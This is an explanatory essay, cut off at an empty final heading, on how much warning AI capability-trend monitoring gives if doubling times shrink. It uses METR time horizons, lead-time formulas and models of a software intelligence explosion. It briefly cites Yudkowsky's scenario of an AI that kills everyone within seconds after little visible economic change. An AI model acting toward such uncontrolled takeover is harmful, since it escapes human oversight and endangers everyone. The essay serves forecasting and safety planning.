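# How much warning trend monitoring gives if AI progress becomes faster than exponential

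## What trend monitoring is and what counts as warning time

Trend monitoring is a way of forecasting when AI systems will be able to do serious harm, for instance by running cyberattacks or carrying out AI research without people. Evaluators give each new model a comparable set of tests, plot the results against the models' release dates, draw a line through the points and extend it to the level that worries them. Companies and governments can treat the date when the line reaches that level as a rough deadline for their safeguards.

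The method assumes that the trend line keeps its slope. AI systems already help build their successors, and if that help grows with each generation, progress could speed up. A forecast based on the old slope would then predict dates that are too late.

### From test scores to a date

The chart that comes up most often in policy discussions is from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Models fail most of them at first and pass most of them a few years later, so no single benchmark covers a long stretch of progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by sorting tasks by how long people need for them. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is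 the time a human expert takes.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, gave examples of tasks of different lengths. A task of a few seconds is picking out which of several files probably holds a password, which GPT-2 could do in 2019. A task of some minutes is writing a short script that processes a table of 50 or 100 rows. One of the longest tasks is repairing a neural network's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside it) after someone has scrambled them. Machine learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well on tasks of that kind.

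METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the model's chance of success for each human task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

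GPT-5's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long GPT-5 works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity work, so the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

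Evaluators plot each model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward represent equal multiplications, so going from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much height as going from 8 to 16. The **doubling time** is the time a measured quantity takes to double, and if it stays constant, the points fall on a straight line. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time for time horizons was about seven months. With a constant doubling time, the wait until the horizon reaches a level *L* is *D* × log₂(*L*/*H*), where *D* is the doubling time, *H* is the current horizon, and log₂(*L*/*H*) is the number of doublings still to go.

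Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, extrapolates from the time horizon of roughly 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the trend holds, models complete week-long tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. Those dates fit a week of 168 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away, or about 27 months. If a week means 40 working hours, as it would to an employer, the same trend reaches it in early 2027. The choice of dangerous level can therefore move the forecast by more than a year even if the slope stays the same.

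METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite behind these figures. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What a bend looks like

Growth is exponential when its doubling time is constant and superexponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking. Superexponential growth bends upward on a logarithmic plot. Some superexponential curves reach infinity on a particular date, called a finite-time singularity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must fail by that date, and the date isn't a prediction.

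The table shows three hypothetical quantities whose first doubling takes six months. Each number is the month in which a doubling ends. The shrinkage in doubling times is greatly exaggerated so that the growth curves diverge quickly.

| Growth | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: every doubling takes 6 months | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 60 |
| Superexponential, no singularity: the *n*th doubling takes 6/*n* months | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 17.6 |
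| Superexponential with a singularity: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 | 11.6 | 11.99 |

On the plot, the exponential row is a straight line. The 6/*n* row keeps getting steeper but has a finite value at every month, while the halving row rises without limit as it approaches month 12. The two curved rows are identical up to month 9, so someone monitoring the data then could see that the exponential trend had failed but not which curve had replaced it.

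A line can also steepen once and then run straight again, which is still exponential growth with a shorter doubling time. Fox reads METR's chart roughly this way, with a doubling time of about seven months before 2024 and about 3.5 months afterwards, when developers began training models to reason step by step. Soon after a line steepens, nobody can be sure whether it will straighten or keep getting steeper.

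Whether growth looks sudden also depends on the timescale. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity in finite time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that one could call this growth continuous, because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution appears suddenly on a scale of millennia.

A more basic doubt is whether the shape of a capability trend means anything. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may be good only for ranking models, showing that one is better than another but not by how much. If so, whether AI is accelerating depends on the scale used. Hours of human work are a more natural unit than a percentage score, but going from one hour to two need not be the same size of step as going from 100 to 200. This problem matters less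 for a forecast than for a theory of AI progress, because "the time horizon passes 40 hours by March" is true or false on any scale. We would still need to know whether anything dangerous happens at 40 hours.

### The time between the bend and the danger

**Warning time** is the interval between an alarm and the moment the dangerous level is reached. It's what remains after several other things have used up their share, as an invented case shows:

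- Month 0: AI tools inside a company begin to shorten the doublings.
- Month 4: the company releases the first model built at the faster pace.
- Month 5: evaluators finish testing the model and publish a score a little above the old line.
- Month 11: three more models have landed above the line, each by a wider margin, and chance no longer explains the gap.
- Month 12: the evaluators raise the alarm, and a government decides to act.
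- Month 20: a model reaches the dangerous level.
- Month 24: the government's measure begins to work.

The **detection delay**, the time between the start of an acceleration and when the data can show it, is 11 months. Raising the alarm takes another month, which leaves a warning time of 20 − 11 − 1 = 8 months. The **response time**, the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it work, is 12 months. The measure therefore arrives four months late, even though everyone did their job. For it to arrive in time, the alarm had to sound by month 8, when the evaluators had perhaps two unusual data points and a good chance of being wrong.

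Evaluators control some of these intervals, including testing. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs for one model should take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment and tasks break and people have to check whether the model passed by cheating. Publication can come much later, and some models are never measured. After METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, its list of recent models without a measurement still included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Access to models before their release would save more time than faster testing, since a company may have used a model internally for months.

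Better measurements also shorten the detection delay. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the old pace, so a modest bend in the trend can easily go undetected. More long tasks with properly timed human attempts would narrow the interval, but such tasks are expensive to make.

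The delay between clear data and an alarm is shorter if people agree beforehand on what will trigger the alarm. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends.

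Evaluators can do little about the rest. They don't control the pace of progress, and each new model adds only one data point. They also don't carry out the response, unless they work for the body that does.

### Where the worry comes from

Before METR published its chart, people already worried that the warning would come too late or be ignored. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people in a group hide their alarm because they are afraid of looking foolish, and each of them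 thinks the others' pretended calm is real.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so they can all walk out without embarrassment. It adds little evidence of a fire, since smoke under a door is a better sign. He claims that general AI (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) will never have an equivalent, and that any signs of its approach will always be open to dispute. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that a computer could play chess without much general ability. The first impressive feats will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a sceptic can explain each of them away.

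The essay also argues that outsiders are poorly placed to predict a breakthrough, because progress depends on what the leading project knows and they know less than that. Even the people who go on to make a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Yudkowsky thinks confident timing is rarely possible beyond a year or two. The essay's closing lines, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted, describe people who wait for certainty as likely to "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case."

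Yudkowsky's 2017 complaint that experts' timelines rested on no model of progress is now dated, since seven years of time-horizon data are at least the beginnings of one. The social half of his argument holds up better. People could still dismiss a score above the trend line as noise, or say the tasks were easier than their human times suggested, as they did with chess after Deep Blue. Grace (2021), a reply to the essay, also takes its claim to be about common knowledge, meaning that no development will make alarm about AI socially acceptable. On that reading, the problem arises after the data are clear, so faster testing would not help. One reader of the essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that governments could perhaps pick a somewhat arbitrary sign and practise reacting to it. RAND's triggers are a step in that direction, but they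 don't include drills.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves open how long the warning signs would last. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, framed that question so that data could settle it. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so a four-year doubling, at 19% a year, would be easy to notice. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and it would already transform the economy.

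The research group AI Impacts compares this definition with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries and one of months or years is only moderate. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test can still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI output triples every year and is simply added to human output. If human output stays fixed, then starting four years before AI output equals it, the whole economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% in successive years. Growth of 2% looks normal, and a sceptic could attribute 7% to a recovery. The 20% year is unmistakable, but only one year separates it from the year in which output doubles.

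World output is a late signal. In an example from the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7. An observer would not accept that a faster mode of growth had begun until the end of the 7-year doubling. Tests of AI models should show a change earlier, which is a large part of the case for monitoring capabilities directly.

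Yudkowsky rejects even the four-year doubling. In a later exchange with Christiano, he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains the underlying idea that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which quantity to graph, but not to those living through it. If that is right, a monitor could be tracking a smooth trend in the wrong quantity. If Christiano is right, there is a curve to see, and a difference of months could determine whether evaluators can distinguish it from a straight line and persuade others while a protective measure still has time to work.

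## How shrinking doubling times cut the lead time

An alarm can give no more warning than the lead time, which is the time left until the monitored quantity reaches the dangerous level. If doubling times are shrinking, a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time overstates the lead time, by an amount that depends on how fast they shrink and how many doublings are left.

In one hypothetical case, the dangerous level is ten doublings away and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take about half a working year. The 3.6-month doubling time is close to Fox's figure for recent time horizons, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about three months.

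### Adding up the doublings

Under exponential growth, the lead time here is 3.6 × 10 = 36 months. It shrinks by one month each month, so the forecast date doesn't change.

Now let each doubling take a fixed fraction *q* of the time the one before it took. If *q* is 0.9, a figure that published forecast scenarios have used, the doublings take 3.6 months, 3.24 months, 2.92 months and so on. Call the length of the next doubling *D*. The total time *S* for *n* doublings is

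*S* = *D* + *qD* + *q*²*D* + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹*D*

Multiplying everything by *q* shifts each term one place along:

*qS* = *qD* + *q*²*D* + … + *q*ⁿ*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels every term except the first *D* and the last *q*ⁿ*D*. That leaves *S*(1 − *q*) = *D*(1 − *q*ⁿ), or

*S* = *D* × (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.9 and ten doublings, *q*ⁿ is 0.349, and the total is 3.6 × 0.651 / 0.1 = 23.4 months. In a faster case, *q* is 0.763, so each doubling takes about 24% less time than the last, and the total is 14.2 months. This value of *q* corresponds to a growth exponent ε of 0.39, which Chan and colleagues take from estimates based on the history of AI research.

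As *n* grows, *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches *D* / (1 − *q*) without passing it. All future doublings, however many there are, fit into that time.

| Months needed for | Constant doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 24% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings | 36 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| 20 doublings | 72 | 31.6 | 15.1 |
| All doublings | no limit | 36 | 15.2 |

In the 10% case the curve reaches infinity in month 36, exactly when the straight line reaches the dangerous level. (That is a coincidence of the numbers, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) happens to be ten.)

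The table also shows that the danger threshold matters less when doubling times shrink. If doubling times stay constant, people who disagree by a factor of a thousand about which task length is dangerous also disagree by 36 months about when AI will reach it. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the gap falls to 8.2 months, and at 24% it is less than one month. The deadline would then depend heavily on *q* and hardly at all on whether month-long or decade-long tasks are the dangerous ones.

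### The continuous version

Progress presumably doesn't wait for a doubling to finish before it speeds up, so models of AI research use an equation in which the pace changes all the time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write the model of Chan and colleagues as

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+ε)

where *A* is the quality of AI software, *c* is a constant, and ε is the **growth exponent**, which sets how strongly the rate of progress rises with capability. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *g* = *cA*^ε. If ε is zero, *g* never changes and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, every doubling of *A* multiplies *g* by 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. For ε = 0.39 that fraction is 0.763. The milder case, with doublings 10% shorter each time, has an ε of about 0.15.

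To find the lead time, use the method in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The time needed for a tiny gain d*A* is d*A* divided by the speed at that point, and adding up these times from today's level *A*₀ to a target *A* gives

*t* = (1 / ε*g*) × (1 − (*A*₀/*A*)^ε)

where *g* is today's growth rate. When the target is infinitely far away, the last term vanishes and *t* = 1 / (ε*g*), which is the date of the finite-time singularity. When the target is *n* doublings away, (*A*₀/*A*)^ε equals *q*ⁿ, so the bracket is the same 1 − *q*ⁿ as in the sum. The smooth curve and the list of doublings therefore agree at the end of every doubling, provided the next one takes the same time in both.

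When the pace is changing, "the doubling time is 3.6 months" can mean several things. A growth rate *g* implies a doubling time of ln 2 / *g* (about 0.693 / *g*), but that is how long a doubling would take if the growth rate stayed constant. If the rate is rising, the next doubling is shorter. Li and colleagues work out both cases for a starting doubling time of 4.5 months and ε = 0.39. If 4.5 months describes today's growth rate, the next doubling takes 3.94 months and the singularity is 16.65 months away. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away.

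The same ambiguity moves the ten-doubling example, in the 24% case:

- If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the dangerous level is 14.2 months away.
- If 3.6 months describes today's growth rate, it is 12.4 months away.
- If 3.6 months is how long the last doubling took, it is 10.8 months away.

Evaluators measure past models, so a published doubling time is closest to the third reading or even older. The example uses the first reading, which makes monitoring look more effective than it would be in practice.

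The 14.2 months also assume that time horizons and software quality double together. The estimate of 0.39 is about software quality, but evaluators watch measures like time horizons, and nobody knows how many doublings of one go with a doubling of the other. If a time-horizon doubling needs two software doublings, each one takes 0.763² = 0.582 times as long as the one before, and the ten doublings take 8.6 months. If it needs only half a software doubling, they take 21.1 months.

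### What a speed-up leaves

The **speed-up factor** *k* is the current pace of progress divided by its pace at some earlier starting date. If the growth rate has gone from *g* to *kg*, the time to the singularity has gone from 1 / (ε*g*) to 1 / (ε*kg*), which is 1/*k* of the time that remained at the start. When progress is twice as fast as it was at the start, half of that time has passed, and when it is four times as fast, three quarters has passed.

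The same rule follows from the list of doublings. After *n* doublings, the next one takes *q*ⁿ*D*, and that doubling and all later ones together take *q*ⁿ*D* / (1 − *q*), so both times have shrunk by the same factor. Li and colleagues show that the rule still holds on average in a version of the model where improvements arrive at random times.

Chan and colleagues calculate how long fully automated research would take to become ten times as fast as today. Starting from a 4.5-month doubling time, they get about 17 months. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In their model the singularity is 19 months from the start, so only 1.9 months remain after the tenfold speed-up. Outsiders who waited until the speed-up was this indisputable would have used up nine tenths of the time.

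For a dangerous level at a finite distance, 1/*k* slightly overstates the remaining lead time. After five doublings in the 24% case, the pace is 3.9 times what it was, so the rule gives 26% of the original 14.2 months, or 3.7 months. The true figure is 2.9 months. The rule is exact for the singularity, which is 3.9 months away at that point, but the dangerous level comes one month before it. The error is small while the dangerous level is many doublings away and grows as it gets closer.

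An observer rarely knows how much time there was when the acceleration began. But if *t* months have passed since then and 1/*k* of the original time is left, then *t* is the other 1 − 1/*k*, so the time left is *t* / (*k* − 1). If the pace has doubled over 12 months, at most another 12 months remain. If it has risen by only half over the same 12 months, at most 24 remain, and if it has tripled, at most 6.

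The figure of two has some empirical basis. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast over the year to October as over the year before. The post's subtitle puts superintelligence within a year on a naive extrapolation "if acceleration compounds", which is consistent with the rule. But a twofold average over a year would also fit a line that steepened once and then stayed straight. In that case, the new slope gives the right date and the 1/*k* rule doesn't apply.

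### Why updating the trend doesn't remove the error

A sensible monitor won't keep using a line from the start of the record. Suppose that after every doubling they take the length of the one just finished and multiply it by the number still to go. Halfway through the example, with five doublings done and five left, the months remaining look like this:

| After five doublings | Constant doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 24% shorter |
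|---|---|---|---|
| Months already passed | 18 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| Time left on the original line | 18 | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| Time left, projected from the latest doubling | 18 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| True time left | 18 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

In the 24% case, updating the trend line cuts the forecast error from nearly 22 months to about three. But the updated forecast is still more than twice the true time left, so someone planning a safeguard that takes four months would wrongly think there was time for it.

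The forecast corrects only for the shrinking that has already happened. The fifth doubling took 1.22 months, and the forecast uses that figure for each of the next five, but the sixth takes 0.93 months and the tenth takes 0.32. Every doubling still to come is shorter than the last one measured, so the forecast is too long at every stage until the end.

The forecast overestimates the time left by a factor of *n*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*ⁿ)), where *n* is now the number of doublings left. This factor doesn't depend on how many doublings have already happened. The forecast improves over time because there are fewer doublings left to forecast. At *q* = 0.763, it overestimates the time left by a factor of 3.3 with ten doublings to go, 2.1 with five, and 1.3 with one.

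| Doublings done (24% case) | Month | Forecast time left | True time left | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 32.4 | 10.6 | month 36.0 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 5.7 | month 23.1 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 2.9 | month 17.4 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 | month 15.0 |
| 9 | 13.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | month 14.3 |

The true date is month 14.2 throughout, but the forecast date moves nearly six months earlier between the third doubling and the fifth, a span of less than three months. On a steady trend, measurement errors should push the forecast later about as often as earlier, so several revisions in a row in the same direction are a reason to doubt that the trend is steady.

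Real monitors would do worse than this one. Scores are noisy, and a trend fitted to a single doubling would jump around, so real monitors average over a longer stretch that includes older, slower doublings. In the 24% case, averaging the last three doublings gives a forecast of 8.2 months, but the actual time is 2.9 months.

A monitor can account for the shrinkage by estimating *q* and using the full formula, but the forecast is sensitive to *q*. The time to the singularity is ten times the next doubling time if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 4.2 times if each takes 24% less. In the ten-doubling example, a *q* of 0.95 gives 28.9 months and a *q* of 0.85 gives 19.3, and it is hard to tell these two values of *q* apart from a few data points.

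Even a perfect estimate of *q* wouldn't give a precise date if progress comes in large steps. In the random version of their model, Li and colleagues find that when each improvement doubles capability, the standard deviation of the time to the singularity is 37% of its average at every stage. At the start of the example, the average is 15.2 months and the middle 90% of outcomes runs from 7.7 to 25.6 months. After five doublings, the average is 3.9 months and the range is 2.0 to 6.6. If each improvement is only 1%, the standard deviation falls to about 4% of the average, so the uncertainty depends on whether AI advances through a few big ideas or many small ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a plan based on their model should refer to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

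### When the formulas fail

All of this assumes that each doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction, but superexponential growth needn't work that way. In Ord's example, d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far. The *n*th doubling then takes roughly 1/*n* as long as the first, as in the 6/*n* row of the earlier table of growth curves, so the total time for all the doublings has no upper limit.

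Progress can reach the dangerous level quickly even without a singularity. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and the *n*th takes 3.6/*n*, ten doublings take 10.5 months, which is less than in the 24% case. The 1/*k* rule fails here, but in the safer direction. After one doubling the pace has already doubled, yet 66% of the lead time is left. The same observed speed-up can therefore leave different amounts of lead time, depending on how later speed-ups compare with it. A monitor who projects from the latest doubling still overestimates the time left, forecasting 3.6 months after five doublings when 2.3 remain.

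The formulas must also break down once doublings become very short. In the 24% case, the tenth doubling takes about ten days, and the last five together take 2.9 months. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can currently take three months or more. They list ways around this, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training, but say it is unclear how far these can go. If doublings can't get much shorter than the time it takes to build the next model, doubling times stop shrinking before the dangerous level and the true lead time is longer than 14.2 months. How much longer depends on when this limit takes effect. The first few doublings take up most of the 14.2 months, and the limit could apply as early as the second, which takes 2.7 months, less than a three-month training run.

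## The feedback loop that would shorten the doublings

Doublings would get shorter if AI took over improving AI. Researchers usually model this with a formula that economists use for how research produces ideas, which is also the source of the 0.39 for ε in the faster case. The formula describes a **software intelligence explosion**, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving its software while the amount of computing hardware, or compute, stays the same. Software here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and code. Chan and colleagues focus on this kind of explosion because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

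### How research produces ideas

The formula goes back to a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is software quality, as before, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets the returns to parallel labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves.

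Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, growth slows as *A* rises. With a β of 1.01, the value that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes a fixed team about twice as long as the last, so a first doubling of 4.5 months would be followed by doublings of about 9 and 18 months.

AI progress hasn't slowed like that, because companies kept hiring. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the growth in research labour at leading companies at about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For software to improve at a steady rate, the extra labour has to cancel the extra difficulty exactly, which means that λ times the growth rate of *E* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

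growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *E* = λ/β

This ratio, called the **returns to research effort** or *r*, is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles once. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from two historical growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately.

### When AI supplies the labour

If AI can do all the research, the size of the workforce depends on how many automated researchers a company's compute can run, and better software lets the same compute run more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's. The middle of that range, 20 million, comes from dividing 10¹³ tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce) per day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses to do a researcher's day of work.

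The model makes *E* proportional to *A*. This is straightforward if better software means running the same AI on less compute, since halving the compute per copy allows twice as many copies. If better software means a smarter AI, the model needs an assumption about how many extra researchers the added ability is worth, and Chan and colleagues call their own assumption potentially questionable.

With *E* proportional to *A*, the formula becomes d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+λ−β), which is the growth equation from the lead-time calculations with ε = λ − β. Each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the pace is multiplied by 2.64 and divided by 2.01, a net gain of 31%, so each doubling in the faster case is about 24% shorter than the one before.

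Progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when *r* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, even though AI did all the research and the workforce kept growing. Full automation alone is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

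Knowing *r* doesn't tell us how quickly the doublings shrink, because ε also equals λ(1 − 1/*r*). The values 1.40 and 1.01 give an *r* of 1.39. The table keeps that *r* and changes λ, using the earlier example in which the next doubling takes 3.6 months and danger is ten doublings away:

| λ | ε | Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.39 | 76% | 14.2 |
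| 1.00 | 0.28 | 82% | 17.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 89% | 22.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 94% | 28.1 |

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas the usual worry is that researchers get in each other's way. Tadepalli rules out values above 1, as do Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. The fast case may therefore understate the lead time even if its *r* is right. With λ at 0.6, the lead time is about eight months longer.

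### What the record says about *r*

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that *r* is probably above 1. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. For language models, one estimate of the halving time was 8 months, and the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months. Some of the fall in running costs came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so they estimated that better software halves both training and running costs roughly every six months. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing.

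In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* by fitting the formula to data on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and measured software quality by the fall in training compute. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9.

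The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. The 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculated their tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation from averages of the central estimates. If *r* were 1.07 and λ stayed at 1.40, the same speed-up would take about five and a half years.

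Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, which pass signals around layers of a network and came from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind the models. Ho and Whitfill think that including more outside research would probably raise *r*, because academia has grown more slowly than the companies.

They also tried a method that doesn't use papers, based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since 2022. The growth rates they give imply an *r* of about 0.96. Tadepalli relies mainly on how quickly models get cheaper to run and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Running costs are arguably the better measure, since they determine how many automated researchers a company can afford.

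The estimates are also biased upward because they all come from years when compute was growing fast, and some software ideas help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training compute is plentiful and small ones when it isn't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case where better algorithms stop helping altogether once compute stops growing. Compute is fixed by definition in a software intelligence explosion, so *r* could be lower than any of these estimates.

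I would not read much into the differences between 0.96, 1.07 and 1.39, since their intervals are wide enough to cover all three. But the three estimates imply different curves, so planners can't get a firm answer from history about whether doublings will get shorter.

### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran the model with uncertain inputs in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company has AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. They ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

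| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, after allowing for limited compute | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation starts with software doubling every three months and divides that time by the immediate speed-up. After each doubling, it calculates the next doubling time from *r* and lowers *r* a little, so that *r* reaches zero when software can't improve any further. Without that limit on software, any *r* above 1 would lead to a singularity.

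About 60% of the runs packed at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% packed in at least ten. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, and the estimate assumes that software accounts for half of that progress. Software alone therefore has to make six years' worth of its usual gains to count as three years of overall progress.

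In the median case, most of the acceleration comes from the immediate speed-up. An eightfold speed-up in software produces four years of overall progress per year before any doubling has shrunk. The doublings then shrink by only about 3% each at first, and they stop shrinking once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its ceiling, because *r* has fallen from 1.2 to 1. About 60% of the range for the immediate speed-up lies above six, the value needed for three years of progress in one if the pace then holds. The headline figure depends heavily on a guess about the size of the initial jump, which is a problem for a monitor who expects to see the doublings shorten one after another.

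That guess has some support. Five AI researchers cited in the paper expected such AI to make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of about 5. A simple economic calculation gave only a 15-fold speed-up in software progress from a 900-fold increase in labour, because the extra researchers would have to share the same compute. The paper's median is 8, below the calculated 15, partly because weaker AI would have used up some of the easy improvements by then.

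Davidson and Houlden's median *r* of 1.2 also depends on several judgements. They began with 1.4, from the computer-vision record, and doubled it because better training also makes models smarter. They raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to 3 because compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

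### Whether compute would hold it back

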